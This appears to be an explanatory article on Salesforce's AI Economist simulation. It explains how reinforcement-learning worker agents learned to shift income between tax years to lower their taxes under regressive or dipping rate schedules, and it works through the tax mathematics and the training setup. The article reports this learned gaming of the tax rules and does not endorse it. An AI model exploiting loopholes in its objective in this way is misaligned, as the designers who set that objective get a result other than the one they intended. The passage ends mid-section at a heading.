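# How reinforcement-learning taxpayers shift income between years to pay less tax

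## The simulated economy and its tax rules

In an economy that Salesforce Research simulated to test income taxes, the simulated workers learned to earn a lot in some tax years and little in others. Under tax rates that fell as income rose, they owed less tax than if they had spread the same income evenly over the years.

The economy comes from the AI Economist, a project to build a program that could find income tax rates balancing equality against productivity. To do this, the researchers needed taxpayers who would respond to the rates. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described a first version with four workers in *The AI Economist* (2020), and a larger, revised version in a 2022 *Science Advances* paper, also called *The AI Economist*. They call the income shifting "tax gaming". Most models of optimal taxation cannot show it because they cover a single period, so taxpayers have no other period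 to move income to.

### Reinforcement learning

The workers learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation (numbers describing its situation) and picks an action. The policy, here a neural network, gives the probability of each action for each observation. The program then receives a reward, a number the designer has defined, and training adjusts the network so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. One complete run of the simulation is an episode, and training repeats the episode many times. Training aims to increase a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Both papers set γ to 0.998, so a reward 100 steps (one tax year) away counts for about 82 percent of an immediate reward, and one 500 steps away for about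 37 percent.

A worker's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with the coin it holds and falls with the labour it has done. The reward has no separate tax term, so tax affects it only by taking coin away. All workers share one network but behave differently because each observes its own skill, holdings and surroundings.

### Gather-Trade-Build

The 2022 paper calls the economy Gather-Trade-Build. It is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Some cells produce wood and others produce stone. An empty source cell has a 1 percent chance of producing a new unit at each step, so materials stay scarce. A worker gathers a unit by moving onto it and occasionally gets a second one. With one unit of wood and one of stone, a worker can build a house, which earns the worker coin and blocks other workers' paths. Zheng and colleagues think of the coin as payment from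 a wider economy that they do not simulate.

The pay for building a house depends on the builder's skill. In the 2022 version, it ranges from 10 to 30 coins, and each worker's skill stays the same for the whole episode. The labour needed for each action is the same for every worker. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list 0.21 units for a move or for gathering, 0.05 for a trade and 2.1 for building a house in *The AI Economist*, a preprint of the journal article. Everyone starts with no coin, and differences in income come mostly from skill and from access to wood and stone.

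Workers can also trade by posting offers to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins. An offer stays open for up to 50 steps. When a purchase offer meets or exceeds a sale offer, the trade goes through at the price of whichever offer came first. A worker chooses among 50 actions at every step: 44 possible trade offers, four directions of movement, building, and doing nothing.

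A division of labour emerges from these rules, though nobody programmed it. Low-skilled workers gather materials and sell them to high-skilled workers, who build with them. The builders earn the most, so the upper tax brackets apply mainly to their income.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax years (called "tax periods" in the 2020 paper) of 100 steps each. Salesforce's *The AI Economist*, a blog post for general readers, compares an episode to a working career, so each tax year would represent a tenth of a career.

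### Brackets, marginal rates and kinks

Each tax year lasts 100 steps. On the first step, the simulated government, called the planner, sets the tax schedule T(z), which gives the tax owed on an income z. At the end of the year, the simulation taxes each worker only on what it earned that year. A worker that earned nothing last year gets no credit for it this year. Because each year is taxed separately, a worker can lower its total tax by changing when it earns income.

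The schedule works by brackets, as the US income tax does. Cut-offs b₁, b₂ and so on divide income into B ranges, and the planner attaches a marginal rate τ to each range. The tax is then

T(z) = Σⱼ τⱼ · [ (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ) · 1(z > bⱼ₊₁) + (z − bⱼ) · 1(bⱼ < z ≤ bⱼ₊₁) ]

where the sum runs over the brackets, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. The first term charges every bracket that the income has filled completely. The second charges the part of the last bracket that the income reaches into.

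Every planner uses the same seven tax brackets. The table lists their cut-offs in coins and the rates of the US-style schedule that the researchers used for comparison. The last column follows from the formula.

| Income bracket (coins) | US-style marginal rate | Tax owed at the top of the bracket (coins) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | 0.97 |
| 9.7 to 39.475 | 12% | 4.54 |
| 39.475 to 84.2 | 22% | 14.38 |
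| 84.2 to 160.725 | 24% | 32.75 |
| 160.725 to 204.1 | 32% | 46.63 |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% | 153.80 |
| above 510.3 | 37% | no upper limit |

One coin stands for 1,000 dollars. The tax schedule uses the US federal cut-offs for single filers in tax year 2019, which the US tax authority announced in November 2018 (IRS, 2018). The 2020 paper describes the schedule as the one for 2018, but this error doesn't affect the results.

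A worker that earns 50 coins in a tax year under these rates pays 10 percent on the first 9.7 coins, 12 percent on the next 29.775 and 22 percent on the remaining 10.525, for a total of 0.97 + 3.57 + 2.32 = 6.86 coins. Its average rate is just under 14 percent, while its marginal rate, the share of the next coin taken in tax, is 22 percent. The marginal rate is the one that matters when deciding whether to build one more house before the year ends. Throughout the year, each worker observes the marginal rate at its current income.

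The graph of T(z) is made of straight segments, and the bend at each cut-off is called a kink. At 39.475 coins, the US-style marginal rate rises from 12 to 22 percent, so the line gets steeper and the kink is upward. If the rate fell there instead, the line would get flatter and the kink would be downward. Marginal rates rise with income in a progressive schedule, so all its kinks are upward, while a regressive schedule has falling rates and only downward kinks.

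The brackets are not remote from what a worker can do in 100 steps. At 22.2 coins a house, the highest pay in the 2020 version, seven houses bring in 155.4 coins and an eighth takes the worker past the cut-off at 160.725. Reaching the top bracket takes 23 houses. (Both figures leave out the cost of any wood and stone the worker buys, which lowers its income.)

The planner keeps none of the revenue. At the end of each tax year the simulation adds up all the tax and hands it back in equal shares, so that a worker's income after tax is

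z − T(z) + (total tax) / N

with N workers. Low earners usually get back more than they paid. The sharing also weakens the reward for saving tax a little. In an economy of four, a worker that cuts its tax by one coin loses a quarter of a coin from its own share of the revenue and gains three quarters. With ten workers it gains nine tenths.

### Four ways of setting the rates

The researchers trained workers under four tax regimes. The first is a free market with every rate at zero, which gives a baseline for how much the workers produce without taxes. The second is the fixed US-style schedule in the table above, which is progressive throughout. Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming under it.

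The third regime takes its rates from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, a standard result in the theory of optimal taxation:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z))

The formula for the marginal tax rate at income z needs three inputs. G(z) is the weight that the government's goal gives to people earning more than z. The researchers made each person's weight inversely proportional to income, so G(z) is small when z is high. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by one percent. a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution around z, and is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A high marginal rate at z would then discourage many people while raising little money from those who earn more than z, so the formula gives a low rate.

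This third input explains why the Saez rates fell with income in the simulation. Textbooks often assume that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail, so some people earn far more than any given high income. The formula tends to give rising rates with such a tail. The tail is short in Gather-Trade-Build because the researchers capped the skills, and few workers earn much more than the rest. For the top bracket, they computed a as m / (m − 510), where m is the average income of those in the bracket. Suppose that the elasticity is 1 and that the top earners have no weight in the goal. An average of 1,020 coins then gives a = 2 and a rate of 33 percent, while an average of 600 coins gives a of about 6.7 and a rate of 13 percent. The same formula could produce a progressive schedule with a different income distribution.

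The fourth regime is the AI Economist itself, a neural-network planner that learns alongside the workers. Its reward is the change in social welfare. At the start of each tax year, it sets a rate for every bracket, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, or leaves the old rate in place. It observes what the workers own, the state of the market and last year's incomes, but not the workers' skill. According to both papers, it reached higher social welfare than the other three regimes.

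The learned planner's marginal rates rise across some income brackets and fall across others. In the four-worker economy of the 2022 paper, they were highest on average between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The 2020 version had a similar dip between 160 and 510 coins, followed by a top rate above those of the US-style and Saez schedules. Salesforce attributed the tax gaming under both the Saez formula and the learned planner to "regressive tax rates", which is imprecise for the learned planner because only parts of its schedule fall. One of those parts begins at about 160 coins, an income that a skilled builder can easily earn.

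### From the 2020 version to the 2022 version

The rules of gathering, trading and building hardly changed between the two papers, but the experiments expanded. The 2020 paper used one map, with water separating most of its four quadrants, and always had four workers, who earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins respectively for each house they built. The simulation assigned their starting positions at random. The planner was trained to maximize the product of equality and productivity. The researchers also recruited people online to play a simplified game, without trading, for real money.

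According to Salesforce, the journal article added economies with up to ten workers, more layouts, and a second welfare goal that sums the workers' utilities, with more weight on the poor. It also tested the learned planner in a one-step economy, where the planner's tax rates nearly matched those from Saez's formula. The article keeps the old map under the name "Open-Quadrant", but starting places now depend on skill. The best builder starts in the quadrant with neither wood nor stone, so it must walk elsewhere to collect them or buy them from others. In the new "Split-World" maps, water divides the grid in two, and only the upper half has both materials.

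The researchers also changed how they set the elasticity in the Saez regime. In 2020 they estimated it by regression from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates. In 2022 they found that regression gave about 0.87 in the four-worker economy, but welfare under the Saez formula was highest when they assumed an elasticity of about 3. They attributed the gap largely to trade, since a builder who works less also buys less from the gatherers. They then used the value that worked best in each setting, which made the comparison fairer to the formula than in 2020.

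Zheng and colleagues tuned both versions of the economy so that incomes under the US-style tax fell into the brackets in roughly the same proportions as in the United States. The simulation resembles the US economy in little else, and they say that their conclusions are not meant for real economies. The code is public, but Salesforce archived the repository in November 2023, so it is now read-only.

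### Gaming and evasion

Zheng and colleagues distinguish tax gaming, which means deliberately earning different amounts at different times, from tax evasion, which means failing to report income. They note that earlier research dealt mainly with evasion. Their 2020 paper also calls gaming "tax avoidance", which fits ordinary usage, where avoidance is legal and evasion is not.

Evasion is impossible in Gather-Trade-Build. The simulation calculates each worker's income from the change in its coin over the tax year, and none of the 50 actions lets a worker declare an income, hide coin or delay a payment. In the papers, "reported" income means earned income. A worker can lower its tax bill only by changing its work, for instance by building fewer houses in one tax year and more in the next.

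## Why uneven income lowers the tax when rates fall

Suppose a tax schedule takes 60 percent of the first 100 coins a worker earns in a tax year and 20 percent of anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years owes 60 coins each year, or 120 in total. If it instead earns nothing in one year and 200 coins in the other, it owes 60 on the first 100 coins and 20 on the next 100, or 80 in total. It saves 40 coins in tax on the same total income.

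The saving arises because the brackets start again from zero every year. Even income fills the 60 percent bracket in both years, while uneven income fills it only once and the other 100 coins are taxed at 20 percent. If the schedule instead takes 20 percent of the first 100 coins and 60 percent of anything above that, a year without income leaves the 20 percent bracket unused. The tax is then 40 coins on even income and 80 on uneven income.

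The worker saves tax even if it still earns some income in the poorer year. Each coin it moves from the poorer year to the richer one lowers its tax by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.4 coins here.

| Income in the two years (coins) | Total tax at 60%, then 20% | Total tax at 20%, then 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 120 | 40 |
| 75 and 125 | 110 | 50 |
| 50 and 150 | 100 | 60 |
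| 25 and 175 | 90 | 70 |
| 0 and 200 | 80 | 80 |

Lawyers and economists have long known the result in the right-hand column, because most income taxes have rising rates. In 1984 the law professor Richard Schmalbeck gave a short proof in *Income Averaging After Twenty Years*. He split an income of 2x into two tiers of x, with a tax rate of r₁ on the lower tier and r₂ on the upper. Compared with someone who earns x every year, a person who earns 0 and then 2x saves x·r₁ in the first year and pays an extra x·r₂ in the second. Over the two years that person pays x·(r₂ − r₁) more, which Schmalbeck called the "fluctuation penalty". At the US rates of 1984, a couple with a taxable income of $40,000 in a single year owed $7,858, nearly 60 percent more than the total of $4,922 owed on $20,000 in each of two years.

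Schmalbeck assumed that r₂ is larger than r₁, but the algebra also holds when r₂ is smaller. With r₁ at 60 percent, r₂ at 20 percent and x at 100 coins, the penalty is −40 coins, which matches the 40-coin saving in the first example.

### Concave and convex schedules

The general rule depends on how the graph of tax T(z) against income z bends. The slope at any point is the marginal rate. T is convex if no chord, a line segment joining two points on the graph, passes below the graph, and concave if no chord passes above it. A progressive schedule is convex because its marginal rate rises with income, and a regressive one is concave because its marginal rate falls.

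The midpoint of a chord is the average yearly tax of a worker that alternates between the incomes at its two ends. The graph directly above or below that midpoint shows the tax of a worker that earns the average every year. Under a concave schedule the chord lies lower, and alternating is cheaper. Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about convex functions, extends this to any number of years. For yearly incomes z₁ to zₙ with average z̄,

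T(z₁) + … + T(zₙ) ≤ n · T(z̄) if T is concave,

T(z₁) + … + T(zₙ) ≥ n · T(z̄) if T is convex.

Under a tax schedule made of brackets, uneven income changes the average tax only if the incomes fall in different brackets, because the graph of tax against income is straight within each one. *Taxes and Income Volatility*, by the economist Peter Orszag, gives the example of a married couple whose taxable income in 2003 was $56,800, the point where the US rate rose from 15 to 25 percent. Another $100 of income would cost the couple $25 in tax, while $100 less would save only $15. If both changes are equally likely, the couple's expected tax is $5 higher than if their income were certain to be $56,800.

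Under the simulation's US-style schedule, a worker that earns 160.725 coins in each of two tax years owes 65.5 coins in total. If it earns all 321.45 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it owes 87.7. This is consistent with workers not gaming the tax under that schedule.

Real tax systems are mostly convex, with some concave stretches. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, gives the example of a single person in Ontario who earns $50,000 one year and $100,000 the next, and pays about $1,900 more tax than if they had earned $75,000 in both years. Orszag found that a 25 percent rise or fall in taxable income across the US population had an average cost of only 0.4 percent of after-tax income. But heads of households (mostly single parents) with incomes between $30,000 and $40,000 paid slightly less tax on average if their income varied. As their income rises, they lose a tax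 credit for low earners, which adds to their effective marginal rate, and the rate drops once the credit is gone. Graham and Smith (1999) found in *Tax Incentives to Hedge* that the corporate tax function is also convex on average, but concave in about a quarter of cases.

### The convex envelope

By earning one income in some years and another in the rest, a worker can bring its average income and average tax to any point on the chord between those two incomes on the graph of T. The lowest average tax it can reach at each average income traces the lower convex envelope of T, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above T. The envelope has the shape of a string pulled tight against the underside of the graph, following the graph where T is convex and running straight beneath any upward bulge.

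In symbols, the envelope at an average income z̄ is

the minimum of p · T(a) + (1 − p) · T(b), subject to p · a + (1 − p) · b = z̄,

where a and b are the incomes in low and high years, and p is the share of years that are low. Using three or more different incomes can't lower the tax any further.

If the worker can earn at most 200 coins a year under the schedule with 60 percent up to 100 coins and 20 percent above, the string runs straight from no income and no tax to 200 coins of income and 80 coins of tax. At an average income of 100 coins, the string gives an average tax of 40 coins a year, while T gives 60. Its slope is 0.4 throughout, so the worker in effect faces a flat tax of 40 percent. This also changes the worker's incentive to work more, because a worker with a steady income of 150 coins keeps 80 percent of the next coin, while one that alternates between 0 and 200 keeps only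 60 percent of any addition to its average.

The yearly maximum matters because it decides where the chord ends. For any income of at least 100 coins, this schedule gives

T(z) = 40 + 0.2 · z

which amounts to a flat tax of 20 percent plus a charge of 40 coins for every year in which the worker earns that much. Packing the same income into fewer years means paying the charge less often. If the worker can earn at most M coins a year, with M at least 100, the slope of the chord is 0.2 + 40/M.

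| Most the worker can earn in a year (coins) | Tax rate along the chord | Average yearly tax on an average of 100 coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 40% | 40 |
| 400 | 30% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24 |

If the worker can earn at most 100 coins a year, it never reaches the lower-rate bracket and gains nothing from shifting income between years. Without a maximum, it could bring its average rate arbitrarily close to 20 percent, given enough years. Gather-Trade-Build has no rule capping yearly income, but a worker's earnings are still limited because a tax year has only 100 steps and wood and stone grow back slowly.

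An episode has only ten tax years, so a worker can't always reach the chord exactly. A worker with 1,000 coins to earn and a maximum of 400 a year needs two full years and one of 200 coins. It pays the 40-coin charge three times and owes 320 coins in total, while the chord gives 300. If it spread the income evenly over the ten years, it would owe 600. The envelope also leaves out the drawbacks of moving income, such as delay.

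### Schedules that rise, fall and rise again

The learned planner's schedule is neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it as a whole, but the envelope still applies. An invented schedule with a similar pattern charges 10 percent up to 40 coins, 50 percent from 40 to 160, 10 percent from 160 to 440 and 60 percent above that. The tax is 4 coins on an income of 40, 64 on 160 and 92 on 440.

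The string follows this graph up to 40 coins, then leaves it and runs straight to 440 coins with a slope of 22 percent. After that it follows the graph again. Alternation can save tax only for a worker whose average income lies between 40 and 440 coins, where the envelope is below T. For an average of 240 coins, the results are:

| Incomes in alternate years (coins) | Average yearly tax |
| --- | --- |
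| 240 and 240 | 72 |
| 200 and 280 | 72 |
| 100 and 380 | 60 |
| 40 and 440 | 48 |
| 0 and 480 | 58 |

A small spread between years doesn't change the tax because both incomes stay in the same bracket. A larger spread saves tax once income in the low year falls below 160 coins, and the tax is lowest when the two incomes are at the points where the string touches the graph. If the spread is wider than that, the worker leaves part of the low-tax bottom bracket unused in low years and pays 60 percent on its last coins in high years.

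A worker can use the dip in rates only if it can earn enough in one year to reach it. A gatherer that can't earn more than 100 coins in a year faces only the 10 and 50 percent brackets. That part of the schedule is convex, so the gatherer pays the least tax when its income is even. For a skilled builder that can earn up to 440 coins, alternating between high and low income lowers the tax over a wide range of average incomes. This fits the account by Zheng and colleagues, in which the high-income workers learned to move income between tax years.

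In the four-worker economy of the 2022 paper, the learned schedule also had a small dip near the bottom, because the average rate on the first 9.7 coins was higher than the rate in the next bracket. Workers could save little from this dip. If the two rates differ by 20 points, a worker that skips a year and earns the income in another avoids the higher rate on at most 9.7 coins, which saves it less than 2 coins.

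### Rates that change between years

So far the schedule has been the same every year. If the planner changes it between years, a worker can lower its tax by choosing when to earn, even if each year's tax is a flat rate. Suppose the rate is 50 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second. A worker that earns 100 coins in each year owes 80 coins in total. It would owe 60 if it earned all 200 in the second year, and 100 if it earned them all in the first.

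When flat rates change between years, the tax saved depends on which year has the high income. Under an unchanging concave schedule the order doesn't matter, and Schmalbeck pointed out that it doesn't matter for the penalty under rates that rise with income either. A worker that picked its high-income years at random would therefore still save tax under a concave schedule, but under changing flat rates it would save nothing on average, because it would pick high-rate years as often as low-rate ones. To benefit from the changes, it has to predict them. Workers in Gather-Trade-Build observe the current year's rates but not next year's, so they would have to learn how the planner tends to set rates.

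Under the US-style schedule, workers can't save tax by earning unevenly, because the schedule is convex, or by earning more in years with lower rates, because it never changes. Both are possible under the Saez formula and the learned planner, which can set new rates every tax year. If a worker under either one pays less than it would have on a smoothed income, part of the saving may come from earning more in years with lower rates.

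### What the saving is worth after the rebate

A worker that pays less tax also receives a smaller rebate, because the rebate is an equal share of the tax revenue. In an economy of four workers, a worker that saves 40 coins in tax loses 10 coins of its rebate, so it gains 30 overall.

The worker's 30 coins come from the other three, whose rebates each fall by 10 coins. Suppose instead that all four workers are identical and shift income in the same way. Each saves 40 coins in tax, total revenue falls by 160, and every rebate falls by 40. Nobody gains, and if shifting income takes any effort, all four are worse off than if none of them had done it. Each worker still does better by shifting, whatever the others do, because its own rebate falls by only a quarter of the tax it saves.

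The rebate doesn't change which pattern of income costs a worker the least. With N workers, it multiplies the cost of a worker's own tax by (1 − 1/N) at every income, so the graph of that cost against income is lower but bends at the same incomes.

### How much of this theory can derive

The direction of the timing behaviour can be derived from the tax schedule alone, using Jensen's inequality, before any worker is trained. Uneven income saves no tax under the US-style schedule, but it does under a regressive one and across the dip in the learned planner's rates. Zheng and colleagues' claim that it is "prohibitively complex" for theory to derive such strategies in an environment like Gather-Trade-Build is therefore too strong as far as direction is concerned. The underlying idea is also much older than the simulation. The economist Aleh Tsyvinski notes that his field usually credits William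 Vickrey, who wrote on the subject in 1939, with the question of how to average fluctuating incomes for tax purposes.

Economists have also derived this behaviour in richer models. *The Global Life-Cycle Optimizer* (Brumm, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2024) models people who work for 40 years, live for 60, and choose how much to work and spend each year. With constant wages and only the 2022 US federal tax on labour income, these people worked the same amount every year. The researchers then added the Social Security payroll tax, which takes 12.4 percent of earnings up to $147,000 and nothing above that. With this tax included, the combined marginal rate drops from 36.4 to 24 percent at $147,000, then rises to 32 percent at $170,050.

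People whose full-time pay was between $123,000 and $134,500 then did best by switching between years well below the ceiling and years well above it, and never earned close to it. Brumm and colleagues call this "earnings flipping" and say that theory predicts it, because it lets workers get part of the way to a convex lifetime budget. They get only part of the way because, in this model, each extra hour of work in a year is more burdensome than the last.

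The same study supports a narrower version of the claim about complexity. Brumm and colleagues had no formula for the best lifetime plan, so they had to search for it by computer. Their program makes random changes to a plan, keeps the ones that help, and repeats the search from many starting points. It took one or two minutes per problem on 80 processor cores. A standard method that works through a grid of possible savings levels took about three hours and found nearly identical plans.

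Even then, the timing of the high years looked arbitrary, Brumm, Kotlikoff and Krause (2024) reported in a July 2024 version of *The Global Life-Cycle Optimizer*. They also reported that small differences in how much people valued the present over the future could change the timing dramatically. If the tax schedule is the same every year, the total tax depends on how many high years there are and how high they are, but not on when they occur. This probably explains much of why the timing looked arbitrary.

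The convexity argument holds a worker's total income fixed and leaves out everyone else, but in Gather-Trade-Build, a builder that changes its plans also changes the market for wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes never reached that bracket. The best builder had bought less wood and stone, and prices had fallen. A builder that takes a year off could also reduce its suppliers' earnings, and they might respond by building houses themselves or gathering less. The planner may also set different rates the next year. The simulation is useful because nobody has derived from the tax schedule what all these workers will do together.

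Setting the best taxes for such workers is even harder. An episode of Gather-Trade-Build has 1,000 steps, but according to Zheng and colleagues, research on optimal taxation over several periods has concrete results only for economies with two steps.

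## How workers shift income and learn to do it

A worker can shift income between tax years only by changing when it gathers, trades and builds. This still gives it a lot of control over its yearly income, because of how the simulation defines income.

### What counts as income

Zheng and colleagues define income as the change in a worker's coin over the tax year, so wood and stone don't count towards it. A worker that gathers 30 units of wood and keeps them owes no tax on them, whatever their market price. The worker earns income from the wood only when it sells it or builds with it.

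A purchase reduces a worker's income immediately, which accountants call expensing. If a builder pays 5 coins for materials this year and builds the house next year, the 5 coins reduce this year's income and the pay for the house counts towards next year's. A builder can therefore have a low income one year while preparing to earn a lot the next.

A worker that buys materials and builds nothing can end the year with a negative income. The lowest bracket starts at zero, so under the formula for T(z) this worker owes no tax and gets no refund. The formula uses only the current year's income, so the worker can't deduct the loss next year either, and further purchases save no tax once income reaches zero.

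For example, a builder might earn 20 coins per house and pay 2 coins for the wood and 3 for the stone. If it builds 20 houses over two years, it earns 400 coins and spends 100, so its total income is 300 coins. As before, the tax takes 60 percent of the first 100 coins and 20 percent of anything above that.

| Plan | Income in year 1 | Income in year 2 | Total tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady: buy for 10 houses and build 10 in each year | 150 | 150 | 140 |
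| Stock up only: buy for 20 in year 1, build 20 in year 2 | −100 | 400 | 120 |
| Stock up and build a few: buy for 20 and build 5 in year 1, build 15 in year 2 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| Build early: buy for 20 and build 20 in year 1, rest in year 2 | 300 | 0 | 100 |

A builder that spends the first year only buying materials wastes 100 coins of deductions. If it also builds five houses that year, the income from them exactly covers the cost of materials for all 20 houses. It then owes no tax for the year and starts the next one with materials for 15 houses.

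A gatherer can shift income in a similar way, by holding its wood in one year and selling it in the next.

### How much a worker can pack into one year

A tax year has 100 steps, and a worker takes one action per step. Building a house takes one step, and the builder must then move, because it can't build where a house already stands. If it already has enough materials, it can build at most one house every two steps, or 50 a year. If it buys materials as it goes, it needs two more steps per house to make two purchase offers, so it can build at most 25 a year.

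The builder in the example can earn at most 375 coins in a year if it buys materials as it goes, or at most 1,000 if it bought them all the year before. Under a regressive schedule, earning more in one year can lower the average tax rate, so stockpiling materials is useful even apart from the deduction.

But such a stock is hard to build up. It would take 50 units each of wood and stone, and an empty source cell takes 100 steps on average, or one tax year, to produce a new unit. A cell also never holds more than one unit, so a full cell produces nothing until someone gathers from it, and a builder can't save materials for later by leaving them in the ground. Either the builder or the gatherers have to collect them during the builder's low-income year.

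The market also limits each worker to five open one-unit offers for wood and five for stone. A worker can't offer more coin than it holds, so at the start of the episode a builder must earn some before it can buy a stock of materials. Offers stay open for up to 50 steps, so one posted in the second half of a tax year can still be open when the next year begins. The seller then doesn't know which year the income will count in.

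The price cap of 10 coins per unit limits what a gatherer can gain by waiting for materials to become scarce. It also guarantees the best builders a profit before tax, since they earn 30 coins per house and the materials never cost more than 20. A gatherer selling at 3 coins a unit would have to sell 54 units in a year to earn more than 160 coins, the level above which the learned planner's tax rates drop. This is one reason tax gaming suits builders better than gatherers.

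### Why uneven income does little harm

A worker's utility depends on the coin C that it holds and on all the labour L that it has done since the start of the episode:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

Economists call the first part isoelastic utility. It rises with C, but more and more slowly. One more coin adds about C^(−0.23) to utility, which is 0.59 for a worker with 10 coins, 0.35 for one with 100 and 0.20 for one with 1,000.

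The reward at each step is the change in u. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode would therefore add up to final utility minus starting utility, regardless of the path in between. A worker that earns 200 coins in one year and nothing in the next ends up with the same utility as one that earns 100 in each, if both pay the same total tax and do the same total labour.

Most economic models of saving instead add up the utility from what a person spends each year. With the same η, spending 200 coins in one year and nothing in the next would give about 15 percent less utility than spending 100 in each. People generally want steady spending, but workers in Gather-Trade-Build have nothing to buy except wood and stone.

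The labour required doesn't discourage uneven work either, because building a house always takes 2.1 units of labour, whether it is the worker's first of the year or its fortieth. In the life-cycle model by Brumm and colleagues, by contrast, each extra hour worked in a year was more burdensome than the last.

Zheng and colleagues tuned η, along with the labour costs and skills, to match the US income distribution. They didn't base it on evidence about how people feel about money.

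### When delay pays

Timing matters to a worker because it discounts later rewards. Each step of delay lowers a reward's value by 0.2 percent, which adds up to 18 percent over a full tax year. Zheng and colleagues kept the discount factor, γ, below 1 for practical reasons and didn't tune it to improve training, so the workers' impatience is a by-product of the training method.

A builder receives its pay as soon as it finishes a house, but the simulation collects the tax only at the end of the year. Suppose that a worker could earn one coin on the last step of this year, at a marginal rate of τ₁. It would keep 1 − τ₁. If it earned the coin k steps into next year, at a rate of τ₂, the coin would be worth

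0.998^k − 0.998^100 · τ₂

from today's point of view. Delay pays if this is more than 1 − τ₁. The table shows how low next year's rate has to be.

| This year's marginal rate | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 50 steps | Delay of 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | below 24% | below 13% | below 2% |
| 40% | below 49% | below 37% | below 27% |
| 60% | below 73% | below 62% | below 51% |

Workers can benefit from delaying income by one step, past the end of the year, even if next year's rate is somewhat higher, because the tax then falls due 100 steps later. They have this incentive under the US-style schedule too, although the delay doesn't reduce the tax they owe. If this year's rate is 20 percent, delaying income by a full year is worthwhile only if the rate drops by about 18 percentage points, but if this year's rate is 60 percent, a drop of about nine points is enough. A full-year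 delay is never worthwhile if this year's rate is 18 percent or less.

The same arithmetic changes the ranking of the builder's four plans. The last column below shows each plan's value as of the start of the first year, assuming the builder trades and builds in the middle of each year and pays tax at the end.

| Plan | Coin kept after tax | Discounted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 160 | 143 |
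| Stock up only | 180 | 125 |
| Stock up and build a few | 200 | 155 |
| Build early | 200 | 190 |

Stocking up without building saves 20 coins in tax but is worth less to the builder than steady work, because the builder spends coin early and earns it late. Building early is worth the most, because it leads to the same tax bill as stocking up and building a few houses, but the pay arrives sooner. If the schedule stays the same, a worker does better to start with a high-income year, provided it can get enough materials in time.

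These values leave out labour and the rebate, and they treat every coin as equally valuable. Including labour narrows the gaps between the plans, because labour is also discounted and a worker that postpones building postpones some of its labour too. For a builder with about 200 coins, the four plans still rank in the same order.

### What a worker can observe and remember

At every step, the worker's network receives the tax rates for all seven brackets, the time elapsed in the tax year, and the marginal rate at the worker's income so far. It also receives last year's incomes, sorted and without names. The other inputs are the worker's own skill and holdings, the open offers and recent prices on the market, and the 11-by-11 grid of cells around the worker.

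The network includes an LSTM, a component that gives the worker a memory by carrying a set of numbers from each step to the next. In principle, the worker could use this memory to track how much it earned last year or how the planner has been changing the rates. But training cuts each worker's history into sequences shorter than a tax year (50 steps in the 2020 version and 25 in the 2022 version) and adjusts the memory based only on its effects within a sequence, so it doesn't directly teach the network to remember something for a whole tax year.

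A worker's holdings can partly replace this memory. If a builder stocked up last year, its wood and stone are among the network's inputs now. The network can learn to build quickly when stocks are large and the rates favour a high income, without a memory of why the stocks are large.

All workers share one network, so training can use everyone's experience. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2020 that a useful behaviour one worker learns becomes available to the others.

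### From no tax to full tax

Training starts without any tax. The network already has inputs for the tax rates, but they are always zero in this phase, so it can't yet learn what they mean. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues also introduced the penalty for labour gradually. Most actions take labour and few earn coin, so an untrained worker that faced the full penalty from the start could learn to do nothing. In the preprint, they give the length of the tax-free phase as 50 million steps in the text but 25 million in a table of settings.

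The researchers then switched on the taxes and trained for another billion steps, or about a million episodes. In 2020, this phase lasted 400 million steps. They capped marginal rates at 10 percent at first and raised the cap to 100 percent over 27 million steps. Without the cap, an untrained planner might have taken nearly everything the workers earned, leaving them little reason to improve.

The learned planner's rates are highly random early in this phase because Zheng and colleagues used entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the training objective. They started with a strong bonus and reduced it over 50 million steps. The planner's rates began to improve after roughly 30 million steps. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because its rates were being evaluated on workers that hadn't yet learned to respond well.

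### What random rates teach

A worker trained under only one tax schedule could learn how many houses to build under that schedule and repeat that number every year, without its network using the tax rates. If the planner then changed the rates, the worker would keep building the same number until further training corrected it.

With random rates, income from the eighth house of the year might be taxed at a marginal rate of 10 percent in one year and 90 percent in another. A network that uses the rates can build the house when the rate is 10 percent and stop when it is 90 percent, which earns a higher reward than ignoring the rates and doing whatever works best on average. Training therefore makes the worker's actions depend more on the rates, and the worker learns how to respond to many different schedules.

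Workers also see plenty of falling rates under these schedules. If the planner picked each of the seven rates independently from 21 equally likely values, all but about one in 2,000 schedules would have at least one downward kink. Even under the initial cap of 10 percent, which leaves only three possible values, about 98 percent would have one.

But workers probably don't learn from random rates to alternate between high-income and low-income years under a stable schedule. When next year's rates are unrelated to this year's, the best response is to work more when rates are low and to rest or stock up when they are high. Under a stable regressive schedule, the rates are the same every year, so the worker has to vary its income without a change in rates to prompt it. It would have to learn this later, once the planner's rates had settled.

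Workers can also learn to game the tax without a random phase. They did so under the Saez formula, which has no planner policy to randomize.

### Linking an action to a tax bill a year later

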